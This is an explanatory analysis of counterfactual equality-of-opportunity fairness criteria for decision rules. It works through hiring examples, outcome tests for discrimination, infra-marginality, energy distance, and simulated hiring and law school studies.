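It is easy to mistake counterfactual opportunity for the probability of getting the outcome. If h stands for the facts about an applicant, the two are related as follows (with densities in place of probabilities for a continuous score):

P(S* = s*, Ŷ* = 1 | h) = P(Ŷ* = 1 | h) × P(S* = s* | Ŷ* = 1, h)

On the right, P(Ŷ* = 1 | h) is the chance of an offer, and the other factor is the counterfactual opportunity. The definitions of opportunity cover only worlds in which the offer is made, so they describe what the applicant is like in those worlds but not how common those worlds are.

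Groups can therefore have equal chances but different opportunities. Suppose an employer tosses a coin to decide whether to make each majority applicant an offer, but makes minority applicants an offer only if their scores are above 0. If we redraw the scores and toss the coins again in each imagined world, everyone has a 50% chance of an offer. But the average score when an offer is made is 0.80 for the minority and 0 for the majority, as under the original rule.

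The reverse is also possible. Another employer ignores qualifications and draws lots, giving each majority applicant a 50% chance of an offer and each minority applicant a 5% chance. Because the decision doesn't depend on an applicant's score, the scores of both accepted and rejected applicants follow the whole normal curve in each group. The groups therefore have identical counterfactual opportunities, although a majority applicant is ten times as likely to get an offer.

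The backtracking conditional can also affect one quantity without the other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss a rule that Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp proposed in 2015 to model how people reason about counterfactuals. It keeps a person's actual background with some fixed probability and otherwise redraws it from the population. They also suggest a blend, which favours backgrounds that are both common in the population and close to the person's own. Here are the results for the minority applicant with a score of −1:

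| Backtracking conditional | Chance of an offer | Average score with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw from the population | 50% | 0.80 |
| Keep the actual score with 90% probability, otherwise redraw | 5% | 0.80 |
| Centre on the actual score, with variance 1 | 16% | 0.53 |
| Blend, with equal weight on commonness and closeness | 24% | 0.42 |

Keeping the actual score 90% of the time makes an offer much less likely, but it does not change the average score among the worlds with an offer. This is because the applicant's actual score never leads to an offer, so all of those worlds come from a redraw. The blend gives the applicant a better chance of an offer than the person-centred conditional does, but a lower average score among the worlds with an offer.

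De Aguas and Jullum report both quantities in an analysis of the UCI Adult dataset, which contains census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a classifier on education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation, and then examined 200 people it had placed in the lower income bracket. When they allowed only the background variable for education to change, and redrew it independently of its actual value, the chance of a favourable prediction averaged 7.6%. In the worlds with a favourable prediction, the average probability that education was higher than the person's actual level was 99.6%. Hours were longer with a probability of 76.6% and occupation was different with a probability of 63.3%, because both depend on education in the causal model. Setting the correlation between actual and imagined backgrounds to 0.9 reduced the average chance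 of a favourable prediction to 3.2%. All of these figures depend on a causal graph that de Aguas and Jullum took from earlier work and did not establish from the data.

They also tested how much we can learn about the accompanying features without specifying how actual and imagined worlds pair up. They asked how often people with an unfavourable prediction would have at least a bachelor's degree in the worlds where the prediction is favourable. This is a group's counterfactual opportunity, limited to people who actually got the unfavourable decision. They calculated it separately for men and women under several conditionals, 18 combinations in all.

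Even if we know how features and predictions are distributed in the actual world and, separately, in the imagined one, we can't tell whether the people who succeed in the imagined world failed or succeeded in the actual one. With only this information, the answer could be anywhere from 0% to 100% in 16 of the 18 combinations. De Aguas and Jullum narrowed the range to a median of about 12 percentage points by adding the proportion of people who get an unfavourable prediction in the actual world and a favourable one in the imagined world. But that proportion depends on how each person's predictions in the two worlds are paired, so data on actual people cannot provide it.

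## What the individual and group criteria require, and what they miss

A person's counterfactual opportunity is a distribution of features, and we can't call it fair or unfair until we compare it with another distribution. Bynum and colleagues define an individual criterion, which compares one person with the whole population, and a group criterion, which compares groups with each other.

### The two criteria and their variants

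Consider a person with covariates x, group a and decision y. Individual equality of counterfactual opportunity holds for this person if, for every outcome y*,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*)

The left-hand side is the person's own counterfactual opportunity to get y*. The right-hand side pools the imagined worlds of everyone in the population and keeps those that end in y*.

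Group-level equality of counterfactual opportunity holds if, for every outcome y* and every pair of groups g and g′,

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g′)

Both criteria cover rejections as well as offers. Both also require the whole distributions to match, so equal averages are not enough.

Bynum and colleagues also describe narrower comparisons. Adding Ŷ = y to the right-hand side of the individual criterion compares the person only with people who received the same decision. They call this equality of recourse opportunity, where recourse means a change that would reverse an unfavourable decision. The group version adds Ŷ = y to both sides and compares, for example, rejected minority applicants with rejected majority applicants. An analyst can also add X = x to the right-hand side of the individual criterion to compare the person with people who have the same covariates, or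 A = a′ to compare the person with another group. Adding both conditions compares a minority applicant whose score is −1 with majority applicants who have the same score.

The original hiring rule fails both criteria. Suppose the groups are equally large, S = {X}, and we redraw scores from the population with the non-informative conditional. The calculations and general results below are not in the paper but follow from the definitions.

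In worlds that end in an offer, a minority applicant's score is never below 0, while a majority applicant's score is below 0 in half of them. Majority applicants get an offer in every world and minority applicants in only half, so two-thirds of the population's worlds with an offer belong to majority applicants. One-third of the population's worlds with an offer therefore have a score below 0. No applicant's own share is one-third, so the individual criterion fails for everyone. It fails even for majority applicants, who have more opportunity than the population as a whole, so a failure shows that an applicant's opportunity is different but not that it is worse.

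The population is a poor baseline for rejection. Only minority applicants are rejected in the imagined worlds, so their distribution matches the population's exactly, and majority applicants have no distribution to compare. The recourse version for rejected applicants has the same problem because the employer rejects no majority applicants.

The population baseline also depends on the size of each group. If the minority makes up 10% of applicants, about 47% of the population's worlds with an offer have a score below 0. Majority applicants, at 50%, are now close to the baseline, while minority applicants are still at 0%. An analyst who measures each group's gap from the baseline would conclude that majority applicants have nearly normal opportunities, even though the employer treats everyone as before. Comparing each person with the other group avoids this dependence on group size.

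### Checking the group criterion without a causal model

In the hiring example, each group's counterfactual opportunity matched its realised opportunity. Whenever the two match, an analyst can check the group criterion using only records of what actually happened. To prove that they match under the non-informative conditional, write M for the mutable background variables, M* for their redrawn version and N for the immutable ones. Suppose, as before, that M and N are independent and that N alone determines which group a person belongs to. The proof has three steps:

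1. M* has the same distribution as M and, like M, is independent of N. The pair (M*, N) therefore has the same distribution as the pair (M, N).
2. The same equations turn background variables into S and Ŷ in both worlds, and group membership A stays the same. The imagined triple (S*, Ŷ*, A) therefore has the same distribution as the actual triple (S, Ŷ, A).
3. Selecting the cases with outcome y* and group a gives the same distribution of S in each, so

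P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, A = a) = P(S | Ŷ = y*, A = a)

The group criterion then requires S to be independent of A given Ŷ, which means that among people who received the same decision, the features in S must have the same distribution in every group. An employer could check this with a table of applicants' scores, groups and decisions. The check itself requires no causal model if S contains only recorded features, but the analyst needs one to infer the value of any background variable in S.

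This makes the criterion easy to use, but the verdict does not depend on history, the same limitation that *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* notes in the 2016 criterion. Two labour markets with identical records get the same verdict even if discrimination in schools produced the records in only one of them. Causal knowledge matters only for deciding whether the assumptions hold and which features belong in S.

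Step 1, and so the result, holds for any conditional that changes only M, does not depend on N and leaves the population distribution of M unchanged, not just for the non-informative one. The Gaussian copula that de Aguas and Jullum use meets these conditions, so the outcome of the group criterion is the same however strongly the copula correlates the imagined background with the actual one.

The person-centred conditional does not qualify, because it spreads out the population's scores. A lemma in von Kügelgen and colleagues seems to imply otherwise. According to the lemma, a conditional preserves the population distribution exactly when it is symmetric, meaning that moving from u to u* is as likely as moving from u* to u. But the person-centred conditional is a counterexample, because it is symmetric and still changes the distribution. A sufficient condition is that the joint distribution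 be symmetric, which also takes into account how common u and u* are in the population:

P(u) × P_B(u* | u) = P(u*) × P_B(u | u*)

The result can also fail when people can change the trait that defines the groups. Suppose an employer hires only applicants with a professional certificate that anyone could obtain, and we compare applicants who have the certificate with those who don't. The records show no offers to applicants without a certificate, so the observed comparison is impossible. But if S is the certificate and we redraw it, both groups get offers in the draws with a certificate and rejections in the draws without one, so the counterfactual criterion holds.

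Independence also matters. If the analyst treats a group's head start as changeable, as in the earlier example, the criterion can hold even when recorded scores differ among the people hired.

### Why the individual criterion can ignore the individual's record

If the records reveal a person's immutable profile, N = n, the same reasoning turns the individual criterion under the non-informative conditional into

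P(S | Ŷ = y*, N = n) = P(S | Ŷ = y*)

The comparison is therefore between everyone who received y* and those among them who share the person's immutable profile. Two minority applicants with scores of −0.5 and −2 get the same verdict if they have the same profile. A person's record matters only if it is evidence about an unrecorded immutable circumstance. For example, a low score might suggest poor early schooling, which the calculation would then carry into the imagined worlds.

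If the individual criterion holds for everyone, the group criterion holds for any groups defined by immutable features. The reverse is not true. Suppose an employer hires every applicant born in the country but hires applicants born abroad only if their scores are above 0. If the same proportion of men and women were born abroad, and their scores have the same distribution, the rule satisfies the group criterion for sex. It fails the individual criterion because place of birth is part of a person's immutable profile. An analyst who uses only the group criterion has to know in advance which groups to compare.

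The individual criterion can also hold for one person under an unfair rule. For example, an employer might receive applications from three equally large groups whose scores have the same distribution. The employer hires every applicant with a score above 0. Among unqualified applicants, those with scores below 0, it hires everyone in the first group, a random half of the second, and nobody in the third. Half of all unqualified applicants therefore get an offer, the same share as in the second group. Members of the second group match the population for both offers and rejections, so the criterion holds for each of them, but only because their treatment happens to be average. The rule as a whole fails because the criterion does not hold for everyone.

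The choice of conditional affects the individual criterion much more than the group criterion. Suppose scores have the same normal distribution in both groups and the employer hires anyone who scores above 0. This rule satisfies the individual criterion for everyone under the non-informative conditional, but for no one under the person-centred conditional. Under the person-centred conditional, each person's imagined scores cluster around a different starting point, and nobody's can match the wider distribution for the population.

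Restricting the comparison to people in the other group with the same covariates solves this problem. The applicant at −2 now has the same imagined scores as an applicant at −2 from the other group, so the even-handed rule passes. The original hiring rule still fails because a minority applicant at −1 needs a score above 0 to get an offer and a majority applicant at −1 does not.

### Lotteries and total exclusion

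Next, suppose that S has the same distribution in two groups, a and b, and that both groups get some offers and some rejections. If the non-informative assumptions hold, we can work out exactly which rules satisfy the group criterion. Let p_a(s) be the probability that a member of group a with S = s gets an offer, and let r_a be the overall offer rate in group a. If f(s) is the distribution of S in each group, the distributions among people who get an offer and among people who don't are

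f(s) × p_a(s) / r_a

f(s) × (1 − p_a(s)) / (1 − r_a)

The criterion requires both to be the same for group b. This means that, for every value of s that occurs,

p_a(s) = c × p_b(s), where c = r_a / r_b

1 − p_a(s) = d × (1 − p_b(s)), where d = (1 − r_a) / (1 − r_b)

Adding the two equations gives

1 = d + (c − d) × p_b(s)

If c and d are equal, both must be 1. The two groups then have the same offer rate, and people with the same value of S have the same chance of an offer regardless of group. If c and d differ, p_b(s) must equal (1 − d)/(c − d), which does not depend on s, so the employer ignores S within group b. The employer also ignores S within group a, because p_a(s) is a fixed multiple of p_b(s).

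So the group criterion holds only if the employer either treats equally qualified members of both groups alike or ignores qualifications within each group. In the second case, the groups' offer rates can differ by any amount. For example, an employer who accepts 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority by lottery satisfies the group criterion, because accepted applicants have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do rejected applicants. If group membership is the only immutable feature that matters, the lottery also satisfies the individual criterion for everyone.

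This is a serious gap in the criteria, because such a lottery is plain discrimination. The recourse version does not close this gap, since rejected applicants also have the same distribution of scores in both groups. An analyst would have to separately compare the two groups' chances of getting an offer.

Checking every outcome prevents some other mistakes. Suppose half of each group is qualified. An employer hires 80% of qualified and 40% of unqualified majority applicants, but only 40% of qualified and 20% of unqualified minority applicants. A minority applicant is then half as likely to be hired as an equally qualified majority applicant. The rule passes the comparison for offers because two-thirds of those hired in each group are qualified. It fails the comparison for rejections because 43% of rejected minority applicants are qualified, compared with 25% of rejected majority applicants.

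If the employer hires nobody from the minority, the criterion cannot be evaluated, because the minority's counterfactual opportunity to get an offer is undefined. Bynum and colleagues do not specify in their definitions whether an undefined comparison counts as a failure.

Leaving out the undefined comparison would be a mistake because it would let total exclusion pass. If an employer hires 90% of the majority by lottery and none of the minority, only rejected applicants can be compared, and their scores are the same in both groups. A simple addition would be to fail any rule under which an outcome is possible in one group and impossible in another. This would catch total exclusion and also the original hiring rule, under which only minority applicants can be rejected, but it would not catch an employer who accepts one minority applicant in a thousand by lottery.

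### One threshold for groups with different qualifications

The criteria can also reject a rule that treats everyone alike. Suppose an employer hires anyone with a score above 0, regardless of group. Scores have a variance of 1 in both groups, but they have a mean of 0 in the minority and 1 in the majority, because of a head start that nobody can change. The employer hires 50% of the minority and 84% of the majority. The average score among those hired is 0.80 for the minority and

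1 + φ(1)/Φ(1) ≈ 1.29

for the majority. Among those rejected, the averages are −0.80 and −0.53. With S = {X}, the group criterion therefore fails for both outcomes.

Under the original hiring rule, the higher average was a sign of a stricter requirement. Here the requirement is the same, but the majority's average is higher because more majority applicants have high scores, so they tend to be further above the threshold.

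Economists and statisticians know this problem from Gary Becker's outcome test for discrimination. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) explains that the test compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally creditworthy Black applicants. Becker proposed the test partly because comparing approval rates can mislead when researchers lack some of the information the bank used.

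The outcome test has its own weakness, called infra-marginality. To find out whether a bank applies a double standard, we need to know about applicants at the margin, who only just qualify for a loan. But a repayment rate is an average over all borrowers, and *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that their levels of risk differ. In Gaebler and Goel's illustration, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and those in the other 64%, because the groups have different distributions of risk. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the first group faces a stricter standard.

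If S were the probability of repayment, any lender who satisfied the group criterion would also pass the outcome test. The average of S among a group's borrowers would be their repayment rate, so equal distributions of S among borrowers would imply equal repayment rates. The group criterion is more demanding because it compares whole distributions and includes people who were refused loans, but those comparisons also depend on people far from the margin.

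Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that infra-marginality affects every fairness measure calculated from a table of decisions and outcomes. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists criticised it because it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, which means it more often labelled them high-risk when they did not go on to reoffend. Its developers replied that people with the same label reoffended at similar rates in each racial group. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject both measures as tests of fairness because both depend on the shape of each group's risk distribution as well as on the threshold.

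Making the measures equal can also cause harm. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues consider diabetes screening in the expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Screening everyone with at least a 1.5% risk would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would need thresholds of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some relatively high-risk Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some low-risk white patients would have an unnecessary one.

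A similar problem arises in the hiring example. Suppose the employer wants to equalise the average scores of the people hired from each group, as a step towards the group criterion, while keeping the majority's threshold at 0. The employer would have to hold the disadvantaged minority to a stricter standard, raising its threshold from 0 to about 0.70, which would cut the proportion of minority applicants hired from 50% to 24%.

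Even that would equalise only the averages. No rule that gives both groups some offers and some rejections can satisfy the group criterion in this example. If a rule did, each group's scores would be a mixture of the same two distributions, one for people hired and one for people rejected, and only the proportions could differ. The ratio of one group's density to the other's would then have to stay between fixed positive limits. But for normal curves with means of 1 and 0, the ratio at score s is e^(s − 1/2), which approaches 0 for very low scores and grows without limit for very high ones. Even a lottery that gives everyone the same chance fails, because the average score of the people hired would be 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Bynum and colleagues report the same difficulty with a random predictor in their simulations.

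### Separating a double standard from different qualifications

Researchers have tried to repair the outcome test by estimating decision thresholds directly. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates each group's risk distribution and decision threshold together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice as well as in theory.

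Gaebler and Goel's method needs less information. It finds discrimination against a group only if the group gets favourable decisions less often and has a higher success rate among its members who get them. They prove that this conclusion is correct under two main assumptions. Decision makers must use a threshold within each group, and the ratio of the two groups' risk densities must move in only one direction as risk increases. The second assumption roughly means that members of both groups are equally hard to judge.

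We can apply the same idea to the hiring examples by replacing success rates with average scores. Under the original hiring rule, minority applicants have a lower offer rate and a higher average score among those hired, so both comparisons indicate discrimination. Under the common threshold, majority applicants have a higher average score but also a higher offer rate, so the comparisons conflict and do not indicate discrimination. Reporting offer rates alongside the group criterion would therefore help an analyst distinguish these two failures. In the 90% and 10% lottery, the scores are equal and only the offer rates differ, so Gaebler and Goel's test would detect no discrimination. The lottery also violates their assumption that decisions follow a threshold.

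Gaebler and Goel's assumption about risk can fail too. In another of their examples, a bank uses the same threshold for everyone, but risk varies more in one group than in the other. That group gets loans less often (38% compared with 50%) and repays them more often (67% compared with 62%), so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination. They present evidence that the assumption holds approximately for loans, bar exams, reoffending and police searches. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

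### When unequal qualifications are themselves the unfairness

Bynum and colleagues would not consider it an error that a common threshold fails. They argue that if even a random predictor is unfair, achieving fairness means changing the process that made qualifications unequal. They suggest leaving the unequal feature out of S if an analyst thinks the inequality is morally acceptable.

The disagreement is partly about what we are judging. Becker's test concerns whether a decision maker applies a double standard, and an employer with one threshold does not. Substantive equality of opportunity also concerns how people became qualified, so an unearned advantage is a reason for complaint even if the employer did nothing to cause it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending rates result from past social and economic discrimination, but they think it misleading to call an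 algorithm unfair for accurately identifying current differences. A failed group criterion is compatible with their view if we take it as a finding about applicants' opportunities rather than as evidence that the employer discriminates.

The choice of S determines what such a finding means. With S = {X}, the averages of 0.80 for hired minority applicants and 1.29 for hired majority applicants could make it seem that majority applicants are held to a higher standard. With S = {U_X}, the part of the score that excludes the head start, the averages are 0.80 for hired minority applicants and 0.29 for hired majority applicants. This correctly shows that minority applicants need a more favourable background to get the same job.

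The criterion can also be satisfied with S = {U_X}. Under the independence assumption, mutable background variables have the same distribution in every group, so the earlier result about equally distributed features applies. An employer who wants to consider qualifications has to give people with the same U_X the same chance. For example, the employer could require a score above 0 from minority applicants and above 1 from majority applicants, which would exactly offset the head start and result in hiring half of each group.

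Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer a single threshold, but they allow that different thresholds may be justified when decisions have wider effects, such as the benefits of a diverse student body or a fairer long-run distribution of wealth. Someone who accepts the substantive view could defend the two hiring thresholds as compensation for the head start. But this version of the criterion requires a causal model to separate U_X from the head start, so the simple check of records is no longer enough.

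Comparing only people with the same covariates can give a different result. Under the person-centred conditional, a minority applicant and a majority applicant who both have a score of −1 have the same imagined scores, even if a head start helped the majority applicant reach that score, so the common threshold passes. This version is closer to formal equality of opportunity because it accepts people's current qualifications as the starting point. Under the non-informative conditional, the threshold fails because the model redraws the two applicants' scores around different group averages.

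The defence that unequal qualifications are the real unfairness explains why a common threshold can fail, but it does not explain why some rules pass. Suppose that 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants are qualified, and let S = {Q}, where Q is 1 for a qualified applicant. Compare two employers:

| | Employer with equal standards | Employer who favours the majority |
|---|---|---|
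| Qualified applicants hired (majority / minority) | 80% / 80% | 89% / 67% |
| Unqualified applicants hired (majority / minority) | 20% / 20% | 33% / 11% |
| Share of those hired who are qualified (majority / minority) | 86% / 73% | 80% / 80% |
| Share of those rejected who are qualified (majority / minority) | 27% / 14% | 20% / 20% |
| Group criterion | Fails | Holds |

The applicants have the same unequal qualifications in both cases, yet the criterion holds only for the employer who adds discrimination to the existing inequality. Unequal qualifications therefore can't explain why the employer with equal standards fails, since the other employer would then fail too. The results differ because the criterion compares people after sorting them by decision, and a biased decision can make the sorted groups look alike.

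The amount of detail in S can also determine whether a rule meets the group criterion. Suppose an employer hires every qualified applicant and nobody else. If S records only whether someone is qualified, everyone hired has Q = 1 and everyone rejected has Q = 0, whatever their group. The group criterion therefore holds even if 90% of the majority and 1% of the minority are qualified. If S contains the scores behind Q, the same rule will usually fail, as the common threshold did. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a related problem with risk categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". A decision maker can choose different cut-offs for each group so that people in the same category reoffend at the same rate, while some members of one group go to jail and equally risky members of the other go free.

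An analyst who thinks unequal qualifications are unfair should therefore also compare qualifications across whole groups, before dividing people by decision. In the table, that comparison is 60% against 40% for both employers.

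## Measuring unequal opportunity in hiring and law school data

Bynum and colleagues tested the individual criterion on simulated job applicants and on the records of real law students. They generated many imagined worlds for each person, then measured the gap between the person's counterfactual opportunity and that of the other group.

### Generating the imagined worlds

Their procedure, Algorithm 1, starts with a causal model, a backtracking conditional and the records of n people. The analyst also chooses n*, the number of imagined worlds per person. The seven lines of the algorithm do the following:

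1. Infer each person's background variables from their record.
2. Start a loop that runs n* times.
3. Draw one alternative background for every person from the backtracking conditional.
4. Run the unchanged equations on these backgrounds to compute each person's imagined features and decision.
5. Add the n results to the collection, with each person's actual and imagined values side by side.
6. End the loop.
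7. Return the collection, which now has n × n* entries.

None of these lines refers to a particular outcome. To find someone's counterfactual opportunity to get an offer, the analyst keeps that person's entries in the finished collection where the imagined decision is an offer. For example, suppose that under the original hiring rule, three passes through the loop give a minority applicant with a score of −1 imagined scores of 0.4, −0.7 and 1.3. The analyst keeps 0.4 and 1.3 for the opportunity to get an offer, and −0.7 for the opportunity to be rejected. With thousands of passes and the non-informative conditional, the scores kept for an offer would trace out the upper half of the normal curve. For a group, the analyst keeps the matching entries of all its members.

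Line 1 is trivial in this example because the score is the background variable. It is harder when several backgrounds fit the same record, as in the simulated hiring data below. Researchers who simulate data know the true backgrounds, but an employer would have to estimate them.

Bynum and colleagues describe the method as brute force and "by nature not scalable". One reason is that the analyst discards every draw that ends in the wrong outcome. Under the person-centred conditional, only about 2% of the imagined worlds of a minority applicant at −2 end in an offer, so collecting 1,000 usable scores for that applicant would take about 44,000 draws. Practically no draw would match an exact value of a continuous prediction, so the paper limits the method to imagined variables with finitely many values.

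Comparing the samples also takes a lot of computation. With 5,000 people and 1,000 draws each, there are five million samples. If half the draws end in the outcome of interest and half the people belong to the other group, comparing one person with that group involves 500 × 1,250,000 pairs, or 625 million. An analyst can use a random subset of the pairs instead, but the result will be noisier.

More recent methods have not solved the computational problem. Instead of drawing possible backgrounds and discarding those that don't fit, *Transporting the Past* moves each one to the nearest background that produces the desired outcome. But the number of possible backgrounds can grow exponentially with the size of the model. If each of 20 equations has two background values that fit the record, there are over a million combinations. The paper leaves inference in much larger models as an open problem.

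### The energy distance

The criterion requires two distributions to be identical, so the analyst needs a measure that is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Bynum and colleagues use the energy distance. Let Z and Z′ be independent draws from one distribution, and W and W′ independent draws from the other. The energy distance is

D = 2E|Z − W| − E|Z − Z′| − E|W − W′|

where E stands for the average and the vertical bars for the distance between two values. The formula compares the typical gap between draws from different distributions with the typical gaps between draws from the same one.

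Under the original hiring rule, a minority applicant is qualified (Q = 1) in every world that ends in an offer. If half of all applicants are qualified, a majority applicant is qualified in half of the worlds that end in an offer. Values of Q drawn from these worlds differ on average by 1/2 between a minority and a majority applicant, by 0 between two minority applicants, and by 1/2 between two majority applicants. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 0 − 1/2 = 1/2. Using the continuous scores instead of Q gives about 0.47.

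The energy distance detects some inequalities that a difference in averages would miss. Suppose one applicant's imagined scores are always 0, while another's are −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both sets of scores average 0, but the energy distance between them is 2 × 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. If the gaps in the formula were squared, it would miss this inequality too, because the result would depend only on the two averages.

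The maximum mean discrepancy, a measure from machine learning, is the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen class. For instance, a function that is large for extreme scores and small for middling ones would separate the two applicants above. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) proves that the energy distance is twice the square of the maximum mean discrepancy for a suitable class of functions, and shows that other classes can sometimes detect differences more reliably.

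The energy distance has two drawbacks as a measure of unfairness. It is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which person has the better opportunity. It also depends on units, so only a value of zero has a fixed meaning. Measuring scores in tenths of a point would make every distance ten times as large, and a feature with a wide range counts for more than one with a narrow range unless the analyst rescales them.

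Even zero is hard to recognise, because two finite samples from the same distribution will differ by chance. If we draw two samples of 100 scores from a standard normal distribution and apply the formula to all the pairs, the result averages about 0.02. Bynum and colleagues do not give a cut-off to distinguish such noise from a small real difference.

### Simulated job applicants

In the hiring study, the protected attribute A is age group, coded 0 or 1, with equal numbers expected in each. Each applicant has two qualifications, X₁ and X₂, and a measure of job success, Y. Two other variables are unobserved. Z_A represents age-related circumstances, which an applicant cannot change, and Z_A′ represents other factors, which are unrelated to age and within the applicant's power to change. The opportunity set is S = {X₁, X₂, Z_A′}.

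The study has two scenarios. Writing N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the equations are:

| Variable | Balanced qualifications | Unbalanced qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Z_A | N(A/2, 1) | N(A/2, 1) |
| Z_A′ | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| X₁ | N(Z_A′, 1) | N(2Z_A + Z_A′, 1) |
| X₂ | N(3Z_A′, 1) | N(3Z_A′, 1) |
| Y | N(X₁ + X₂ + 2Z_A + Z_A′ − 1, 1) | N(X₁ + X₂ + 2Z_A + Z_A′ − 2, 1) |

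The important difference is that X₁ depends on age-related circumstance in the unbalanced scenario. This dependence could represent unequal access to training earlier in life.

Bynum and colleagues generated datasets of 500 applicants and fitted several linear regressions to predict Y, each using a different subset of the covariates but never A. They counted a prediction as favourable if it was above 0 and unfavourable otherwise. They then ran Algorithm 1 with the non-informative conditional, which redraws Z_A′ and the random variation in the qualifications but leaves A and Z_A unchanged.

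With balanced qualifications, every model that uses only mutable covariates satisfies the individual criterion. In the equations, the features in S and the prediction all come from redrawn variables, and the redraws follow the same distribution for every applicant. The features that accompany a favourable prediction therefore have the same distribution for everyone.

A model that also uses Z_A fails. Suppose a regression recovers the true equation for Y, so that an applicant gets a favourable prediction if X₁ + X₂ + Z_A′ exceeds 1 − 2Z_A. The total must exceed 1 for an applicant with Z_A = 0, but only −1 for one with Z_A = 1. In the worlds where they succeed, their totals average 4.80 and 3.53 respectively. These figures, like the other calculations in this section, follow from the equations and are not in the paper.

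Leaving out Z_A makes the predictions less accurate, because circumstance affects job success in this simulation. The full equation accounts for 97% of the variance in Y, and the best model without Z_A accounts for 84%.

With unbalanced qualifications, no model satisfies the criterion. The simplest case is a random predictor. Its decisions don't depend on the applicant, so selecting the worlds with a given decision doesn't change the distribution of X₁. For an applicant with circumstance Z_A = z, the redrawn X₁ has mean 2z, because Z_A stays fixed, and variance 2, with one unit from Z_A′ and one from the random variation. Across a whole age group, Z_A also varies, which adds 2² × 1 = 4 to the variance. X₁ therefore has variance 6 in each group, with a mean of 0 in one and 1 in the other. Even if an applicant's mean equals the other group's, the applicant's variance is only 2, compared with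 the group's 6.

Selecting by outcome with other predictors changes these distributions but cannot make them match. As with the common hiring threshold, a match for both outcomes would require the ratio of the group's density to the applicant's to stay between fixed limits. The group's variance is 6 and the applicant's is 2, so the ratio grows without limit for extreme scores. This argument does not apply to a model that uses only Z_A, which gives each applicant the same prediction in every imagined world. The distributions still do not match under that model, because the applicant's scores have variance 2, while people in the other group with the same prediction have a range of circumstances and so a wider spread of scores.

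Bynum and colleagues find that a model that uses neither Z_A nor X₁ can pass once the analyst leaves X₁ out of S.

The failure is not mainly about age, however. For a random predictor and X₁ alone, the energy distances are:

| Comparison | Energy distance |
|---|---|
| One age group with the other | 0.23 |
| An applicant with the other age group, when their means are equal | 0.15 |
| An applicant with the other age group, on average | 1.40 |
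| The same average, if age had no effect on circumstance | 1.17 |

Most of the average distance comes from differences in circumstance within each age group, which are large in this simulation compared with the difference between the groups. The individual criterion treats all of these differences as unequal opportunities. The group criterion, whose distance here is 0.23, is more informative about age discrimination in particular.

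Bynum and colleagues present the applicants' distances as boxplots, without a table of values. Readers can see which models have distances close to zero, but not exactly how much worse one failing model is than another. For this simulation, the equations are stronger evidence than the plots because they show that the passes and failures do not depend on one particular sample.

### Law students

The second study uses data from a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, published in 1998. Bynum and colleagues analyse a random sample of 5,000 students. The task is to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be high or low. The records contain each student's sex, score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT), earlier grade-point average, and race, which the study reduces to majority or minority.

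The causal model comes from *Counterfactual Fairness*. In it, the LSAT score L and the grade average G each consist of a part that depends on race and sex and a residual that does not:

L = f_L(race, sex) + U_L

G = f_G(race, sex) + U_G

The residual U_L is how far a student's score is above or below the average that the model predicts for their race and sex. The study compares four predictors:

- a random predictor
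- a full predictor, which uses race, sex, L and G
- an "unaware" predictor, which uses only L and G
- a counterfactually fair predictor, which uses only estimates of the two residuals.

When the opportunity set contains only the residuals, S = {U_L, U_G}, the random and counterfactually fair predictors pass for the same reason as in the balanced hiring scenario. Their predictions depend only on chance or on the residuals, so race and sex make no difference to the result once we redraw the residuals from one distribution for everyone.

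The unaware predictor doesn't use race, but it still depends on race through the LSAT. Suppose the average LSAT score is 37 in the majority and 32 in the minority, and a school predicts high grades for anyone who scores above 38. A majority student then needs a residual above 1, while a minority student needs a residual above 6. The counterfactually fair predictor removes this difference by giving the same prediction to students with the same residuals, even if their LSAT scores differ.

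That predictor is somewhat less accurate. When *Counterfactual Fairness* tested similar models on the full grade scale, the typical prediction error was 0.918 for the residual-based model, 0.894 for the unaware model and 0.873 for the full model. A random predictor also passes, so passing does not show whether a predictor is accurate.

All four predictors fail when the LSAT score is added to the opportunity set, S = {L, U_L, U_G}. Whether the score belongs there is a moral question, but including it alongside its residual guarantees failure here. In the illustration above, L − U_L is 37 in every imagined world of a majority student and 32 in every imagined world of a minority student, so the two students' opportunities have no point in common, whichever predictor is used. A difference of a hundredth of a point between the groups' averages would have the same effect, so failure does not show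 that the inequality is large. To judge its size, we would need the distances, which again appear only in boxplots.

Much of the result with residuals alone also follows from the method. A regression on race and sex produces residuals that average zero in each racial group, and the non-informative conditional then redraws them from the same distribution for everyone. The random and counterfactually fair predictors would therefore pass in any dataset analysed this way. The law school records affect how badly the other predictors fail, but they could not have shown that the residuals are equal opportunities.

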